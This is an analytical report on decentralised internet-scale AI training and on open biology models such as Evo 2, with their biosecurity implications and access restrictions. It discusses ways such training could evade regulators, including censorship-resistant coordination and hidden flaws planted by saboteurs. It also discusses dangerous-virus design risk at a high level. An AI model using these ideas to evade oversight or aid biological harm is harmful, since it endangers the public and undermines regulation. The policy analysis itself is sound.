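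Anybody could join the Covenant run, but participants needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few people have at home. Pluralis-8B came much closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their gaming computers. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive parts, so each graphics card had to hold only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre, a stricter measure than the share of time spent training.

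### What the open implementations added

DeepMind published the central idea, so Prime Intellect deserves neither credit nor blame for it. But DeepMind had tested it only on models of up to 400 million parameters, and people can't learn from a description of an algorithm how to deal with a machine in another country that suddenly goes offline.

Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo, an open version of the method, in July 2024, according to Plushcap's list of the company's posts. It then trained a model 25 times larger than the largest DeepMind had trained with the method. The company's published software drops any machine that hasn't sent a signal for six seconds, lets new machines copy the current model from another participant, and keeps searching for the fastest route for passing data between machines. The team still had to go back to a saved checkpoint when it lost four of twelve machines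 at once.

Without INTELLECT-1, someone else would probably have soon demonstrated training over the internet at this scale. Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model in a public test in 2024, according to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. INTELLECT-1 finished in late November that year, so the public might have waited only weeks for another demonstration. Volunteers had been training smaller models together since before DiLoCo existed. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one such project from 2021, which used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days a job that would have taken one standard eight-processor machine over three months.

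Yet a training method can still matter after a better one replaces it, because the new method often incorporates the old one. Almost nobody has a reason to download INTELLECT-1 today, but later developers have built on the techniques used to train it. Covenant AI combined DiLoCo's long gaps between exchanges with much heavier compression. By its own comparison, this cut the average exchange from 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1 to 70 seconds for a model seven times as large. The lead time of the first implementation therefore understates its influence.

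Most of that influence has been on other small groups. Leading firms gain less because they have fast connections between their own machines, and because Google was improving DiLoCo anyway. Google's *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way for machines to exchange part of the model while they continue training. Muon, the training method that Moonshot AI adopted, probably helped a large developer more than all of Prime Intellect's networking software did.

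Scammers don't need open software for training models over the internet, because they can fine-tune a downloaded model. Those who might use the software to do harm have plenty of chips in several places and a reason not to put them together. For example, a government might be avoiding inspections. It could start from DeepMind's paper and hire engineers, so open software would save it some months of work at most. That saving could make the project possible for a poorer group, but such a group would also struggle to get enough chips.

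### Rules that rely on large data centres

Large data centres are convenient for regulators because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out, they are easy to detect and only a few organisations have them. If people could train equally powerful models across thousands of small sites, regulators would have no obvious site to inspect.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, wherever the computers were. But it is difficult to find out that the training happened and decide who is responsible. Nous coordinates its training runs through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and advertises the network as "censorship-resistant". A future run of this kind might continue after a court ordered its organisers to stop.

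No participant in Pluralis's system holds the whole model, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a way to prevent participants from assembling it. Such a model would be neither open-weight nor under one company's control. Users couldn't download it and remove its safeguards, but a government that wanted it withdrawn might have to persuade hundreds of people to disconnect.

So far, though, every run in the table has had a named company behind it. Pluralis operated the gateway contributors used to join, and the runs had public dashboards. Recruiting strangers in secret is also hard. Someone hiding a dangerous project would do better to use a few sites of their own, which is closer to what large firms are considering. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would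 still be very large, so regulators could find them and count them together.

Strangers can also sabotage a run. Nous says that verifying participants' work in practice is an open problem. Covenant AI's software checks whether a site's changes improve the model's predictions, especially on the text assigned to that site. This catches lazy or careless participants, but it might not catch someone who improved the model in general while adding a hidden flaw.

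### How far it could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for the largest models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

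Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, because bandwidth now looks like less of an obstacle than getting enough chips. It offers two comparisons for how large a network could become:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Over 100 days that would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4 and above the EU's threshold.
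- **Bitcoin's** network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been a frontier run in 2025.

The second comparison, with Bitcoin mining, is very generous to AI training over the internet. Bitcoin miners are paid automatically for work that anyone can check instantly, and nobody has found an equally simple way to check and reward AI training.

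Existing networks may also have less computing power than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the largest network, which was then training Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that a leading data centre was about 300 times faster. But Lidin and colleagues report about 17 sites, each processing roughly 12 million tokens every 21 minutes. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is only 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the data centre more than 4,000 times faster.

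The runs published since then don't suggest 20-fold growth either. By the same rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is only 1.7 times as many as Consilience took the year before, and less than a fifth of the number planned for Marin 535B, which used donated processors. Pluralis-8B took far fewer. One large run could change this, but in 2026 a small group that wanted to train a big model was still better off finding a donor with a data centre.

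Reinforcement learning on an existing model may be a more realistic way to get around the rules than training from scratch. It needs less computing power, tolerates slow connections and starts from models that large firms have already published. Hardware also limits this approach, because each contributor's equipment must be able to run the model. INTELLECT-2's weights take up about 64 gigabytes, while Kimi K3's are far too large for a volunteer's computer.

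## Biology models from non-profit and university groups

Large firms' open chatbots are poor substitutes for most biology models, which learn from DNA sequences, protein shapes or similar data rather than mainly from text. Small groups also do much more of the work in this field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024, and universities built most of them.

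The replacement argument needs to be tested again for biology models, and the result differs between two of the best-known releases. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, had no close equivalent when it came out, while Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of several copies of a Google model.

### What Evo 2 predicts

Biologists write DNA as a string of four letters, A, C, G and T. Evo 2 predicts the next letter from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a model trained on enough genomes learns which letters are normal at each position. If the model gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.9 and a mutated letter 0.01, it rates the mutation as 90 times less likely, which suggests that the mutation is harmful.

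Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, used such scores to judge mutations in human genes, including BRCA1, where some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Evo 2 can also write new DNA by predicting one letter at a time. When the team had it write sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome, nearly 70% of the genes resembled known gene families, compared with 18% for its predecessor, Evo 1. The team made these comparisons on a computer and did not grow a bacterium from the sequences.

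The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, viruses that infect bacteria, plants and animals. A smaller version has 7 billion parameters. The team put the weights, code and training data online on 19 February 2025, which makes Evo 2 a fully open model. A year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reported more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face. Other scientists had used the model to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals.

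### The viruses Arc left out

Brixi and colleagues removed from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. They did not want to release a tool for designing or altering human viruses.

Evo 2's developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses badly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested data exclusion on protein models and found it effective and selective but not necessarily durable. This is consistent with a warning that Evo 2's developers had given about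 their own model.

Arc's decision to leave human viruses out of Evo 2's training data probably mattered more than the similar filtering of the Deep Ignorance language models' data. Evo 2 was the best open genome model, so nobody could download a stronger, unfiltered one instead.

Other developers don't have to follow Arc, though. Epoch AI's catalogue lists 38 models that used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Researchers have good reasons to build them. Vaccine makers, for example, would like early forecasts of how viruses will mutate. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, mentions a model trained on pre-2020 sequences that predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in a key part of the coronavirus.

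### Who else could have released a model like Evo 2

The closest earlier model was Evo 1, released in 2024 by mostly the same people. It had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, only from bacteria, similar single-celled organisms and the viruses that infect bacteria. Another open model, megaDNA, could write whole virus genomes, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*, but it was trained only on viruses that infect bacteria.

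No large firm appears to have published its own open genome model on Evo 2's scale. Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome in June 2025, four months after Evo 2, and at first let people use it only through Google's servers. AlphaGenome predicts the effects of mutations, so it can replace Evo 2 for some medical research, but it isn't built to write new genomes. Epoch AI names one biology model larger than Evo 2, the Chinese protein model xTrimo, which has 100 billion parameters.

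Nvidia employees also helped to build Evo 2, and Nvidia offers the model through its own software for biologists. By the usual rule of thumb, training the model took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than the planned total for Marin 535B. Few universities could pay for such a run on their own. Epoch AI puts the cost of a run less than half that size in the high millions of dollars.

If Arc had not trained Evo 2, Nvidia could have looked for another partner, or a Chinese institute might have built something similar. A wait of one to two years for a comparable model seems plausible, but this is a guess. With an average wait of 18 months, Commey's formula implies that about half of any risk the release added remains after a year. That is a much bigger difference than any recent language model from a small group has made.

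### Boltz-1 and the other copies of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and anyone can download it. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind published a paper about AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but did not release the code. Instead, it let scientists use the model through a website for non-commercial work only. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, so Google had a business reason to withhold the code.

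Other developers started copying it at once.

| Model | Developer | Available from | Terms at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | Non-commercial download |
| Protenix | ByteDance | By November 2024 | Non-commercial |
| AlphaFold 3 itself | Google DeepMind | 11 November 2024 | Academics, who had to apply for the weights |
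| Boltz-1 | MIT | Mid-November 2024 | Anyone, for any purpose |

*Boltz-1* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues) claims accuracy equal to AlphaFold 3's and results on a par with the best commercial models on a range of tests. The developers made these comparisons themselves. The preprint is dated 19 November 2024, just over six months after Google's AlphaFold 3 paper and eight days after Google made AlphaFold 3 available to academics.

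MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* calls Boltz-1 the first open model of its quality that companies could use commercially. That seems right, and permission for commercial use was nearly all the release added. Two large Chinese firms and a start-up had already published models of the same kind, which university biologists could use. Boltz-1 probably gave small drug companies access a few months earlier than they would otherwise have had it, since ByteDance and Chai Discovery later allowed commercial use as well.

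A ban on commercial use would not have stopped someone planning a crime from downloading HelixFold3 or Chai-1. Boltz-1 therefore added almost nothing to what criminals could already get, though it gave honest companies something they couldn't otherwise have. It is one of the best examples of the replacement argument working as its defenders claim, and two of the substitutes came from large firms.

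Large firms' open models matter elsewhere in biology too. About one in five models in Epoch AI's catalogue is a modified version of an earlier one, and the most common starting point by far is ESM-2, a protein model that Meta published in 2022. Large firms have published protein models since 2021, but most of the largest open genome models have come from others.

### Viruses designed with Evo

Scientists at Stanford and Arc have used the Evo models to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. They first described the work in September 2025, and *Science* published it on 6 August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

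The team modeled its designs on ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes that biologists have studied for decades. Evo 1 and Evo 2 generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the team made 285 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen of these (5.6%) produced phages that infected the intended strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some differed a good deal from any known phage. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, which a mixture of similar natural phages could not do. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

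This was the first time anybody had used AI to design a complete, working genome, so it is evidence that genome models can do more than produce plausible-looking sequences. It is weaker evidence about dangerous viruses, because the team chose a tiny, harmless and very well-understood phage, and the published models could not produce the genome without a lot of additional computing and laboratory work by specialists. An outside scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* stressed the low success rate and doubted that it would improve dramatically, because the data for training such models will stay limited. Arc is more optimistic and expects to design larger genomes.

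Some of the designs in the experiment came from Evo 1, which was already public, though Arc reports that Evo 2 did better at this task. Without Evo 2, the team would probably still have made working phages, but fewer.

### Safeguards and the tools that worry experts

Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch AI's catalogue have any documented safeguard. More than half of those are large chatbots such as Claude, which Epoch AI includes because people use them for biology. Among the specialised models, about 17 (1.4%) have a documented safeguard. Roughly six of these rely on removing dangerous sequences from the training data, as Evo 2 does. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented pre-release risk assessment.

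Many of these models may not need safeguards, so the numbers may be less alarming than they sound. For example, a program that predicts whether a small molecule will bind to a protein involved in cancer doesn't obviously need a virus filter. Epoch AI may also have missed a few safeguards, because it used a language model to read most of the papers and checked by hand only the cases where the model found one. It did not assess whether the safeguards work.

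The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI biology tools on how much they could help someone do serious harm. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 of the tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that each needs a closer look. The other 29 were in neither group. The ratings are expert judgements of what a tool could contribute, and they don't show that anybody has misused one.

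Aharony says that hardly anyone directly measures how much these models could help an attacker. A model's size is a poor guide, because larger biology models don't consistently outperform smaller ones. Aharony concludes that a single experiment might show that the worry is exaggerated, or that the problem might need a whole new field of research.

### How much help a design model is

People who think the present risk is low point out that a sequence is harmless until someone obtains materials, makes the virus and gets it to work, and each step takes skill that a model can't supply. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told Axios in August 2026 that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. The phage work supports this view, since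 experts with a good laboratory failed 94% of the time with one of the simplest viruses.

This is a strong reply to fears about amateurs, but the main concern with design tools has always been skilled users. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished chatbots, which can bring more people up to a basic level of skill, from biological design tools, which may let skilled people do more. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* similarly warns that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible. A group that already has a laboratory and trained staff might lack only the design.

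The open release of Evo 2, a genome model, makes the most difference to people who know enough biology to use its designs but can't afford to train a model themselves. A state weapons programme has the staff to use such a model and the money to train one, so withholding Evo 2 would only delay it. An amateur can't use the model at all. Nobody knows how many people with the necessary knowledge want to cause a pandemic. There may be very few, but even one success could do enormous harm.

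AI agents may enlarge this middle group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI firms, says that agents built on language models can already choose and operate several biological tools. A better open chatbot from a large firm can therefore make a small group's biology model easier to use and more consequential, even though it makes a small group's chatbot redundant.

General models could also make the specialised ones less important. If chatbots learn to reason about raw DNA as well as they do about text, nobody would need Evo 2. Aharony considers this possible but uncertain, because biological data differ so much from writing.

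The low-risk view seems right about Evo 2 as Arc released it, mainly because of the viruses missing from its training data and the difficulty of the laboratory work. Neither reason depends on large firms having released something better, so the existence of Llama or Kimi is not a good argument for releasing the next genome model.

### Restricting access to models and data

Large firms have become more cautious about their own biology systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to selected developers and government partners, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Anthropic withholds protein design from ordinary users of its most capable model. Because access to these systems is restricted, none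 of them is an open substitute for the models that small groups release.

Vetting also lets a firm detect some misuse. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped five cases between December and August in which people might have been using its models to support biological weapons work. Anthropic stressed that intent is hard to judge. Arc cannot detect such cases among people who run Evo 2 on their own computers.

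Guerra is more worried about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those from the pharmaceutical industry, which are mostly secret. An August 2026 RAND report, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposes nine measures, including tiered access that would still let scientists with a legitimate need get the most sensitive data. RAND is also developing a questionnaire that lets developers estimate the risk of their own models, which could help a university group with no safety staff.

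AlphaFold 3 was a test of restricted access, and the result isn't encouraging. Google published a detailed paper but withheld the model, and Baidu released a copy in under four months. Copying may get easier. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AISI, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can rebuild such tools from limited public information, and the UK institute expects agents to improve at this. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation may therefore have to withhold details of how it works, which academics find much harder to accept than having to apply for access.

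Rules based on computing power would cover few of these models. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. That order no longer applies (Peppin et al., 2025) because President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2, which was trained with more than 20 times that many operations. Most biology models are far smaller than Evo 2 and would have fallen below the threshold. GovAI also doubts that computing power is a good guide to their risk.

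More than 100 researchers have backed restricting access to some biological data instead. Newsmax's *Scientists: AI Could Misuse Bio Data, Design Harmful Viruses* (2026) summarises their proposal, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Governments would leave most biological data open but require researchers to apply for access to a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data, much as researchers already do for private medical records. One of the proposal's backers, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, also helped develop Evo 2.

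For small groups, a limit on new data has an advantage over leaving each developer to decide, as Arc did, because it would apply to everyone who wants to train on the data, including large firms. The limit can't withdraw data that are already public, and a badly run application system would hurt scientists at poorer institutions most, a risk noted in the proposal. Governments would also have to decide which data to restrict, and Pannu says experts have not yet agreed on a list.
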